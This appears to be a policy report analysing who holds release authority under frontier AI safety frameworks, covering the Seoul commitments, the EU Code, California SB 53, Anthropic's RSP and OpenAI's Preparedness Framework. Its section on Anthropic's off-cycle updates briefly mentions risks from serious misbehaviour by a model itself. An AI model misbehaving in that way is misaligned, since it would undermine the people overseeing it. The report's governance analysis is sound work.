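# Who decides under frontier AI safety frameworks, and who answers when a commitment is broken

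## The decisions a safety framework must assign, and six questions for finding who makes them

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer explains how it will identify severe risks from its most capable models and what it will do about them. "Frontier" refers to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. Most frameworks rely on thresholds, which are levels of capability, such as being able to give a novice real help with a biological weapon, at which the developer must assess the model further or strengthen its safeguards. Safeguards include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how people use it, limiting who has access, and protecting its weights, the numerical parameters a thief would need to run a copy.

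*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, traces the idea of a safety framework to METR's own 2023 proposal and dates the first company policy to a pilot that September. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere. Nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development.

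All twelve had something that METR classed as accountability, but the category is broad. It includes published test results, outside reviews and channels for staff complaints as well as internal governance, so a company can qualify without naming the person who approves a release.

### Four decisions and a promise to assign them

Much of the structure these frameworks share comes from the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced voluntary commitments by sixteen companies. Each company promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. The text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), implies four decisions about any powerful model.

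Someone must judge whether the model has reached a threshold. Someone must judge whether the safeguards are good enough. Someone must accept or refuse the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. Finally, someone must release the model or hold it back. The signatories committed to go ahead "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy the model at all.

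A company may spread these decisions across several people, and whoever makes an early decision can settle the later ones. If the manager of the evaluation team concludes that a model falls just short of the threshold, an executive may never consider the residual risk. It is therefore necessary to identify who makes each decision, not only who signs the release.

Commitment VI of the Seoul text commits companies to develop and keep reviewing internal governance frameworks, including by "assigning roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources to do so", but it does not specify which roles. A company could keep this commitment by giving every decision to its chief executive, a committee of scientists or the head of the product division.

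The original sixteen signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, but not NVIDIA. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records that more organisations had joined by February 2025. Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, lists NVIDIA among the twenty that eventually signed.

### The test case

Governance language is easiest to judge against a dispute. The same one serves for every company here:

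> A model is seven days from release when evaluations show it has crossed the company's threshold for biological weapons. The safety team asks for a four-week delay, and the head of product objects.

The safety team's request is plausible. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for a hypothetical developer, includes such a threshold, which a model reaches when it can guide non-experts well enough to significantly raise their chance of making a weapon that causes mass casualties. Before releasing such a model to the public, the developer would check the identity of users who want help with advanced biology, monitor for misuse, and confirm that thousands of hours of red-teaming (deliberate attack by testers) had found no universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats the safeguards across the board. A company that started this work when it learned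 its evaluation results could easily need more than a week.

The product head might also have a reasonable case: the existing filters may suffice, the evaluation may overstate what a real novice could do, or rival models may offer the same help. Each argument concerns a different decision among the four, and under a badly drafted framework each might go to a different person or to nobody.

### Advising, deciding, overseeing and auditing

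Four roles are easy to confuse, partly because companies give them similar titles. An adviser examines the evidence and makes a recommendation, as the safety team does in the test case when it asks for a four-week delay. The decision-maker grants or refuses the delay. An overseer, typically a board of directors or one of its committees, monitors how management handles such matters and may have the power to reverse a particular decision. An auditor takes no part in the decision but checks whether the company followed its procedure and whether the procedure is adequate. A "council" could have any of these roles, and identifying which one requires looking at its powers.

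Large companies outside AI usually arrange the same jobs according to the "three lines" model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). IIA (2020) presented the model as suitable for organisations of any size, with a governing body above the three lines and outside auditors as a further source of assurance. CRI's *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, an advisory firm's summary of a later revision, describes the lines. Managers who run the business are responsible for the risks their work creates. Specialist risk staff supply expertise, monitor the managers and challenge them. Internal auditors give an independent opinion on the whole arrangement.

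Chartered IIA's *New lines* says that nobody can be independent of management and take on management's responsibilities at the same time. Where an internal auditor does hold a management role, somebody else has to provide assurance over that activity. If an AI company seats its head of audit on the committee that approves releases, the head of audit can no longer audit those approvals independently.

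The risk-management model leaves ownership of a risk with the people who profit from taking it, which in the test case could well mean the product head. Its supporters argue that these people know the product, control the budget and can change things, and that a separate safety department which "owns" the risk lets everybody else ignore it. FMSB (2026), a standards body for financial markets, concluded after discussions with practitioners that firms do better when ownership sits close to where the risk arises, with expert challenge alongside, and that problems tend to recur where responsibility is scattered and nobody answers for the whole. This is the considered opinion of people in finance, not a measurement of outcomes, and a bank's risk staff have decades of loss data that an AI safety team lacks. The arrangement also depends heavily on the experts having the power to do more than comment.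 If the product head owns the risk and the safety team can only comment, the AI model will ship in seven days even if the team objects.

### What the EU Code requires

The most detailed official text on the subject is the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, drafted by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025. Companies that sign it can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the relevant one here. Meta and NVIDIA are not on the list.

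That chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) deals with "systemic" risks, broadly those of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Under Measure 8.1, signatories "clearly define responsibilities for managing the systemic risks stemming from their models" at all levels of the organisation. The measure names four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The last three correspond to the three lines, and oversight corresponds to the board above them.

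The drafters went further and described an arrangement that a company can adopt if it wants regulators to presume that it has met the measure:

- A specific board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees the process.
- Executives who run risk-creating business, such as the head of research or head of product, own the risk and delegate parts of it to operational managers.
- At least one other executive, for example a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process, including by conducting risk assessments. This person "must not also be responsible for the Signatory's core business activities" that may produce the risk.
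- A head of internal audit, or someone equivalent, gives the board assurance that the process is adequate.

Smaller companies may use lighter versions, such as a single board member in place of the committee.

A company that followed this description would be reasonably well prepared for the test case. The product head could own the risk but could not also be the executive in charge of monitoring it, and a board committee would be responsible for overseeing them both. Measure 8.2 would entitle the safety staff to adequate money, people, computing power and access to information. Measure 8.3 lists room for staff to challenge decisions about risk as one sign of a healthy culture.

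Even so, Measure 8.1 does not establish whose decision prevails, because none of its four responsibilities is to approve or refuse a release. Measure 4.2 allows a company to proceed only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable", but does not specify who determines this. A company could give the decision to its chief executive or a committee and still fit the description above, although one could infer that the risk's owner decides, since owning a risk means managing it. The Code does require disclosure. The framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility, and a report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, must describe how the company reached its decision to proceed with a given model.

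The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) used Measures 4.2 and 8.1, among others, to compare decision-making at eight developers, including Meta, which has not signed.

### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is binding law and much less specific. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter predecessor, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The act covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, but only those whose revenue, including affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must have a framework (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The test case falls within the statute's subject because the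 statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with a biological weapon that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

A company in this group must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" ten subjects. Two relate to decision authority. One is "Reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy" a model or to use it extensively inside the company. The other is "Instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

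The law requires a company to describe how it "approaches" internal governance, but the legislature did not specify what the governance practices should be. The law refers to "the decision to deploy" but does not assign that decision to anyone. It also has no counterpart to the Code's rule that the person monitoring a risk must not run the business that creates it.

Legislators had considered a stricter version of the bill, included in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). It would have required developers to describe matters such as their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own protocol. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the late date was meant to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. Neither provision is in the statute that passed.

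So the more legal force these texts have, the less precise they tend to be. The Seoul signatories promised that roles would exist. California requires a public description of governance practices and makes it unlawful to disregard the framework that contains it. The voluntary Code specifies which kinds of executive should hold which responsibilities and keeps two of them separate. None of the three provisions on responsibility names who can release a model over the safety team's objection, so the only place to look for that is the company's own text.

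### Six questions

The gaps in those texts, and the differences between advising, deciding, overseeing and auditing, suggest what to look for. Examples come from the frameworks of four companies that don't have their own sections in this report, in the versions METR excerpted in December 2025.

1. **Who decides?** The answer should be a post or a body, attached to a verb that settles the matter: approves, decides, determines. Cohere's chief executive delegates final authority over whether a product is safe and ready to the chief scientist. At Naver, the South Korean internet company, the board or its risk management committee makes the final decision on risks that a working group brings to it. Both are clear answers, though a chief scientist sits much closer to the product than a board does.

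2. **Who advises, and can they block?** "Reviews", "consults" and "recommends" are advisers' verbs. A power to block needs a stated consequence, for instance that no release may happen without the adviser's signature. A power to delay deserves the same attention. An adviser who could stop the clock for four weeks would win the test case without ever deciding whether the model was safe.

3. **What must be written down?** The minimum is the evidence, the recommendation, any dissent, the decision and the reasons for it. If the safety team makes its request in a meeting and nobody records it, a director or regulator who asks six months later will find only a release date.

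4. **Who above management can see or reverse the decision?** Seeing and reversing are separate powers, and timing can defeat either. At Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, engineers must tell the leadership team and the board immediately when a model exceeds the company's benchmark thresholds, while a designated employee reports to the board on implementation every quarter. In the test case only the immediate notice would be sure to reach directors within the seven days. Whether they could then do anything is a further question.

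5. **Who may change the rules or grant an exception?** A product head who cannot win under the existing threshold may try to move it. At G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, a governance board that includes the general counsel and the head of technology risk proposes changes to the framework, and an executive committee approves them. That tells an outsider who could raise the threshold, and also that the final word belongs to management.

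6. **Who is told of a breach, and what follows?** A breach is any failure to do what the framework promises, whether or not harm results. G42's governance board investigates reports of non-compliance and takes material cases to the same executive committee. A complete answer would also include what that committee must then do, and what happens if its own members committed the breach.

The questions concern published commitments, and a company may have internal procedures that answer them better. When a question has no published answer, someone inside the company may still hold the power to decide, but outsiders cannot tell who it is or hold that person accountable.

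### The method on an invented clause

The following clause belongs to no company, but its vocabulary will be familiar to anyone who has read a few frameworks:

> Senior leadership will review safety evaluations before any major release, in consultation with the Safety Council. Significant concerns will be escalated as appropriate, and the Board will be kept informed.

Taken phrase by phrase, it commits the company to rather little.

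| Phrase | What it assigns | What it does not assign |
|---|---|---|
| "Senior leadership" | The task belongs to executives | Which executive; the product head may be one |
| "will review safety evaluations" | A duty to look at the evidence | A duty to decide anything, or a standard for deciding |
| "before any major release" | A deadline for the review | Who judges what is "major"; any check on internal use |
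| "in consultation with the Safety Council" | A chance for the Council to give its view | A power to block or delay; a written record of the advice |
| "Significant concerns" | Nothing | Who judges significance |
| "will be escalated as appropriate" | Nothing definite | Who escalates, to whom and how fast |
| "the Board will be kept informed" | Some information for directors | Whether it arrives before release; any power to reverse |

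In the test case, the product head, as a member of senior leadership, could read the evaluations, hear the Safety Council's case for a four-week delay, release the model on schedule and mention the matter at the next board meeting. The chief executive could instead order the delay. Everyone would have complied with the clause either way, so it does not assign the decision. It partly answers the questions about advice and oversight and does not answer the other four.

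A company that wanted to be pinned down could manage it in the same two sentences:

> The chief executive decides whether to release a model that has crossed a threshold, but only after receiving written advice from the head of safety. If the head of safety objects, the company must hold the release until the board's risk committee has read the objection and confirmed or reversed the decision.

Under this clause, if the head of safety objects in writing, the model cannot be released on day seven unless the risk committee has met, read the objection and sided with the chief executive. The head of safety can therefore force a delay, but not one of a full four weeks. The chief executive can still approve the release, but not without the board learning of the disagreement. The first, second and fourth questions have answers. The third is mostly answered, because the advice must be in writing,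 although the reasons for the decision need not be. The questions about changes and breaches are still open, and the gap about changes is serious because nothing in the clause would stop the chief executive from rewriting it on day six.

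## Anthropic: the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models, calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It published the first version in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. The latest revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current in mid-November.

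Under version 3.4, two people make the final decision: the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), an employee responsible for carrying out the policy. The policy has no rule for when they disagree.

### How a decision reaches the two officers

The formal procedure centres on the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months to explain what dangers its models pose and why it continues to develop and deploy them. Anthropic's subject experts assess the risks and write a draft. Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence, and the drafters may revise the report in response. Anthropic will usually also ask trusted outsiders for comments.

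The chief executive and the RSO receive the draft and the criticism. They "make the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment. They must then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect most of the board.

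The experts and internal critics are therefore advisers, and the board and the LTBT ordinarily learn of a decision after the two officers have made it. But if a decision to go ahead rests largely on the risks other companies' models already pose, the board and the LTBT must both approve the Risk Report.

Staff who object cannot block anything, but their objections accompany the report. A chief executive who overrode a written warning would have to give that warning to the directors.

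Who signs a determination matters more when there is no clear pass mark and the evidence is hard to interpret, because reasonable people can then reach different answers. In February 2026, shortly before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It conceded that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

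### The RSO's six duties

Anthropic lists six duties for the RSO and adds that the list is not exhaustive.

1. The RSO proposes updates to the policy as needed. The chief executive must join in the proposal and the board must approve it, so neither officer can lawfully rewrite the rules alone in the week before a release.

2. The RSO approves "relevant model development or deployment decisions" on the basis of the company's risk assessments. This is the most powerful of the six, because approving is what a decision-maker does. The policy does not define which decisions are "relevant".

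3. The RSO reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. A contract can do a lot to settle a release date before anyone has evaluated the model: if the sales team has promised a large customer access by a certain day, a four-week delay means breaking that promise. An RSO who reads the contract first can ask for a clause that permits delay. The duty is only to review, however, and Anthropic does not specify that the RSO can refuse the deal.

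4. The RSO oversees the policy's implementation, "including the allocation of sufficient resources". That would justify a demand for more evaluators or more computing power for safety tests. It does not clearly include the power to take either from another department.

5. The RSO receives and addresses reports that the company may have broken the policy. Staff can also take such reports to an executive who does not answer to the RSO, and a complaint about the RSO's own conduct can go to a board member.

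6. The RSO makes "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application".

The sixth duty covers questions like one that arose in Anthropic's first year under the policy, when the company replaced some placeholder tasks in its tests of how well a model could act autonomously. On one reading of an ambiguous passage, it should also have amended the policy. Anthropic disclosed this in October 2024, defended the new tasks as a better measure and rewrote the passage. The ambiguity had little consequence in that case. But one obligation in version 3.4, to publish a risk analysis of a newly released model, depends on whether the model is "significantly more capable" than those already analysed, so whoever interprets that phrase can determine whether the obligation applies.

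### If the chief executive and the RSO disagree

The phrase "the CEO and RSO will make the ultimate determination" most naturally means that both must agree, so either can stop a plan by withholding approval. The RSO's second duty, approving releases, supports this reading because it would have little point if a release could go ahead without the RSO's approval.

Anthropic nevertheless does not call this a veto. If the two officers deadlock, the policy does not provide for an appeal to the board, require Anthropic to hold the model back in the meantime, or require a record of the disagreement. It also does not specify who appoints the RSO, who the RSO reports to, or who can remove the RSO. The last omission may be the most important, because a chief executive with the power to replace the RSO could get around a refusal by appointing someone willing to approve.

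The RSO could try to settle the matter by using the power of interpretation to rule that "and" means both. A chief executive determined to release the model would presumably dispute that ruling too.

Rohan Sharma, an American delegate to the international standards committee on AI, raised much the same problem after Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (2026), he counted the joint determination among the company's "substantive safeguards". He advised investors to ask how management, the board and the LTBT would resolve a disagreement, and who makes sure the company has the necessary approvals before it proceeds.

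Sharma proposes that companies specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it, what must change before work resumes and who can override it. Anyone who overrides a pause would have to put their name and reasons on record before the release. He also wants the finance chief to work out what a 90-day delay would cost before anyone approves a launch. He reasons that a company that cannot afford to wait will not wait, whoever has the authority. Anthropic could adopt the first proposal by adding a few sentences to the RSP, and the cost estimate would test whether it could afford to follow them.

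### Releases between Risk Reports

Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each new model, so many models will be released between reports. The August 2026 report, published on 14 August, covered the company's models as of 15 July. A model released on 16 July might not appear in a Risk Report until the next one, due by mid-February 2027, seven months after the model's release.

Anthropic narrows the gap with "off-cycle updates". When it publicly deploys a model that it judges significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis of the new model. If a model is used only inside the company, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from serious misbehaviour by the model itself or from the automation of research.

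The procedure for Risk Reports does not expressly extend to these updates. The policy does not require staff to criticise an off-cycle analysis, the two officers to sign it or anyone to send it promptly to the board.

Sometimes the two officers have already approved the release, because their decision on the last Risk Report can include plans for future models. Otherwise, the only approval mentioned in the policy is the RSO's, under the second duty. The chief executive can still intervene as head of the company, but on paper the RSO has a more distinct role in an ordinary release than in the periodic report, where the two share the decision.

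According to Sharma, Anthropic's share filing describes case-by-case decisions on developing and deploying models. Before each release, an internal group called the Frontier Red Team analyses capabilities that could help cyberattackers, and the company may then delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. Sharma relies on the RSP rather than the filing to identify who decides. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on the review process that precedes deployment of models the company uses internally.

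### How the role changed from version 1.0 to version 3.4

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. That version also committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next capability level and adequate safeguards were not ready. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, was RSO for the first year.

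Version 2.0, of October 2024, expanded the RSO's duties and added written reports on capabilities and safeguards, along with internal criticism of both. It also dropped the requirement to run tests specified in advance. Staff instead had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic said its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. That is plausible, since a test that was demanding in January may be trivial by June. Even so, the change removed the board's early say in what would count as evidence and gave more influence to the people who judged that evidence at the end.

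A critic on the LessWrong page *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* thought this made the whole policy worse. In the critic's view, the first version had let Anthropic treat a crossed red line as safe after the fact, by deciding that the test had been too cautious. The second went further, because the trigger for stronger safeguards was now "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan". That description is harsh, given that the two men received written evidence and criticism before deciding, but it is accurate that the decision was theirs.

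The central promise survived all these changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". An RSO could refuse a release under that promise just by pointing out that the required safeguards were missing.

Version 3.0, of February 2026, no longer makes the promise unconditionally. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The two officers therefore have to decide whether the benefits of going ahead justify the risks, which is a looser test. An RSO who wants to refuse has to show that they don't, whereas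 before it might have been enough to show that a safeguard was missing. The policy's changelog records no change to the RSO's duties in the four revisions since.

### Should a co-founder hold the post?

In October 2024 McCandlish handed the post to Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the company's chief science officer. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) also advertised a new job, Head of Responsible Scaling, to coordinate the many teams whose work the policy requires. The Head of Responsible Scaling has no part in the decision under version 3.4. That version does not name the current RSO, and whether Kaplan still held the post in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

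Both known RSOs co-founded the company and ran part of its technical work while in the role. The obvious objection is that such a person judges the dangers of models that he or his colleagues built, after working for years towards the success of the business that sells them. A second signature adds little protection if the two signatories have similar views.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) strengthens the objection. It describes a structure in which a company owned by the seven co-founders, including Amodei, would hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. The special share that carries those votes pays nothing, and the LTBT would still choose most directors. But a co-founder serving as RSO would both check the chief executive's release decisions and share control of an important block of votes with him.

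The EU Code of Practice, which Anthropic has signed, supports the same conclusion because it separates owning a risk from monitoring it. The RSO does both, approving releases and overseeing whether the company follows the policy. A chief science officer is much better placed to own the risk than to monitor it independently.

There is also a good case for having a co-founder as RSO. An RSO has to understand contested technical evidence, get resources from other departments and tell the head of product that a launch can't go ahead. A compliance manager three levels down would find each of these difficult. A co-founder has direct access to the chief executive, and dismissing one over a safety objection would be embarrassing and probably public. A fully independent RSO with no standing in the company might make excellent objections without delaying a release.

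Anthropic's choice of RSO, however, gave the role more standing than independence, which would have to come from somewhere else. The policy provides for a roughly annual outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures, but that review comes after the releases it examines. A stronger arrangement would keep a senior executive as RSO and let someone with no role in building or selling models refer a disputed release to the board before it goes ahead.

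### The separate framework for SB 53

Anthropic describes the RSP as voluntary and uses other documents to address legal requirements that go beyond it. One of these is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote for California's SB 53. The RSO's powers under the RSP do not automatically extend to that framework, which could matter because the RSP and SB 53 cover different events.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in the RSP for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". California's statutory definition begins at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If a model helped someone kill 60 people with a pathogen, that would be a catastrophe under the statute but might not be one under the RSP, in which case the RSO's duty to approve the release might never have applied.

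Responsibility for the smaller disaster therefore depends on the roles in the compliance framework, as does much of the legal force of any promise about the RSO. SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under the statute, but Anthropic says only that the RSP "may serve some regulatory requirements". If the compliance framework assigned approval to a different officer, or to "management" in general, the promise to obtain the RSO's signature could remain voluntary.

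### The test case at Anthropic

In the test case, a model crosses a biological threshold seven days before release. Anthropic has two such thresholds. A model reaches the lower one when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. Anthropic already has protections for such models, called ASL-3, which include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, special access for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find ways round the defences. A model that crossed only the lower threshold would need protections at least as strong as ASL-3, and the safety team might struggle to explain why it wanted four more weeks.

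The higher threshold is a harder case. A model reaches it when it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses for such models. If that work is unfinished on day seven, the safety team can point to a specific plan that the release would contradict. If it is finished, the argument is about residual risk, and the product head may properly raise the model's benefits.

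The release needs the RSO's approval, so the request for a delay goes to the RSO and, in practice, no doubt to the chief executive too. Neither the safety team nor the product head makes the decision. There are four possible outcomes.

| RSO | Chief executive | What follows under version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | The model ships on day seven despite the safety team's objection |
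| Refuses | Refuses | The model waits, for as long as the two officers choose |
| Refuses | Approves | The model should wait, since it lacks the RSO's approval, but no procedure resolves the deadlock |
| Approves | Refuses | The model probably waits, because the chief executive runs the company; the RSP has no rule on the point |

The third row is the most worrying case for the safety team. The RSO has the stronger argument from the policy's text, but the policy does not require anyone to take the dispute to the board before the model ships. If no Risk Report is due that week, it does not even require the officers to tell the board promptly that there was a dispute.

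On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, CNN). The case has been partly hypothetical since then, because while the pause lasts, a safety team facing a general release would get its four weeks without having to persuade anybody.

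The RSP permits the pause, but Anthropic does not present it as a duty under the policy. Since version 3.1, the policy has made explicit that the company may stop development or deployment even where no commitment requires it to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called the company's recent steps voluntary and unilateral and hoped to formalise them over time. Version 3.4 does not specify who may end such a pause or whether the RSO must agree.

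## OpenAI: the Safety Advisory Group recommends and leadership decides

At OpenAI, a staff body called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) examines the evidence about a model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and may reject the recommendation.

The arrangement comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), mostly from its Appendix B. The latest known text is version 2, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement of 18 August, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no successor among its posts from 7 October to 9 November, so version 2 probably still applied in early December 2026.

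### What the SAG sees and what it may recommend

The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI promises safeguards during its development too.

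Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance which scores indicate that a model may have reached a threshold. The SAG receives the results in a Capabilities Report. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as attacks by human experts, a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. The SAG also weighs how reliable the tests were, so the scores alone do not decide the finding.

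Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, OpenAI prepares a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways severe harm could occur, matches each to safeguards, presents evidence of how well they work and estimates the residual risk. The SAG can then recommend release, request more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release. Such conditions might resemble OpenAI's September 2026 plan to open the most advanced cybersecurity functions of its Astra model to a group of testers first.

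The SAG's listed options do not include a flat refusal. OpenAI also asks the SAG to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing severe risks. The instruction is sensible enough, because decision-makers soon stop listening to advisers who demand a month's delay when a small fix would do. But it puts some of the pressure to release on the advisers, before the decision-maker has considered the case.

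The people who prepare the two reports also have influence, and OpenAI does not specify who they are. The SAG may ask an independent expert for an opinion on the evidence but does not have to.

The four decisions from the Seoul commitments divide as follows.

| Decision | SAG | Chief executive or designee |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model reached a threshold? | Makes a finding | No specific role, but makes "all final decisions" |
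| Are the safeguards good enough? | Assesses them and recommends next steps | Approves or rejects the recommendation |
| Is the residual risk acceptable? | Assesses the risk | Accepts or refuses it |
| Should OpenAI release the model? | Recommends | Decides |

The SAG has the most authority over the threshold. It also approves the threat models, which describe how a capability could lead to disaster, and makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. These powers matter because a finding that a model is at High brings OpenAI's promise about safeguards into force. It is unclear whether the chief executive could overturn such a finding, as opposed to the advice that follows from it.

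### "OpenAI Leadership" is one person

Appendix B assigns the final decisions to "OpenAI Leadership", which it defines as "the CEO or a person designated by them". OpenAI sets no limits on who the designee may be and does not commit to announcing the choice. The CEO could make a release decision personally or delegate it to the head of research or the head of product.

The same person appoints the SAG's members and its chair. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed, so a chief executive who wanted to remove an adviser could let the term end instead of dismissing them. The chair, a role OpenAI expects to rotate, "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG", so a divided group's official position may be the chair's alone. OpenAI describes the SAG as a cross-functional group of company leaders, but the framework doesn't list the members, set a minimum size or exclude people who run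 products.

The SAG also cannot hold up a release by failing to reach a view. OpenAI states that leadership can decide without the group's participation because the SAG does not have the ability to "filibuster". A rule like this is defensible, since otherwise a few members could block any model indefinitely by never finishing their review. A deadline for the SAG's advice would also have prevented this, while guaranteeing that leadership received the advice before deciding. The exception as written has no conditions, so leadership need not show that the SAG was slow or that the matter was urgent.

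If a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, for example because new evidence changes the company's view of a model's safety, OpenAI can ask the SAG to fast-track a report. An approaching launch date would not qualify by itself. The SAG chair should also coordinate an immediate response with leadership. OpenAI sets no specific deadline for the fast track and does not say who can request it.

Because one person makes the decision, there can be no deadlock like the one Anthropic's two officers could reach, and that person would find it hard to shift responsibility for a bad release onto others. The drawback is that no other member of staff can stop the release. Unlike Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the SAG's chair cannot withhold approval and can only argue that the chief executive is making a mistake.

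### Would anyone learn that leadership had rejected the advice?

OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), along with the SAG's decision and reasoning. The SAG must explain itself to leadership, but OpenAI does not promise to document why leadership rejected a recommendation, and does not say that leadership must give the SAG its reasons.

Outside the SAG, employees are the people most likely to notice when leadership doesn't follow its recommendation. They may request a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. An engineer who read that the SAG wanted stronger safeguards, and then saw the model released without them, could infer that leadership had rejected the recommendation and report it under the company's policy for raising concerns. The board's safety committee can also ask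 for information.

It is much harder for the public to find out whether leadership went against the SAG's recommendation. For major releases, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its testing, the results and its "reasoning for the deployment decision", with redactions where necessary. That reasoning could consist entirely of the case for release. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish the SAG's recommendation or to disclose that leadership went against it.

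Leadership's power to reject the SAG's advice does not extend to ignoring the framework. If the SAG finds that safeguards do not sufficiently minimise the risk of a High model, a chief executive who releases it anyway must either believe that the SAG is wrong or break OpenAI's promise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes version 2 as clearer than its predecessor about how tests and safeguards fit together, but concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not state how sure it must be that safeguards work. That criticism is fair, and the loose standard also gives leadership room to disagree with the SAG without visibly breaking a rule.

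OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 illustrates how little information can reach outsiders. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. If a model reaches that level, version 2 requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its new, stricter security requirements. By 18 August, some training and evaluation met them, but many other tasks were still on hold.

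Someone had to judge that the new controls were good enough for the permitted work to continue. Both August statements attribute the conclusions and the pauses to "we". Neither mentions the SAG or identifies who decided, so they don't show whether leadership followed the SAG's advice, rejected it or acted before receiving any.

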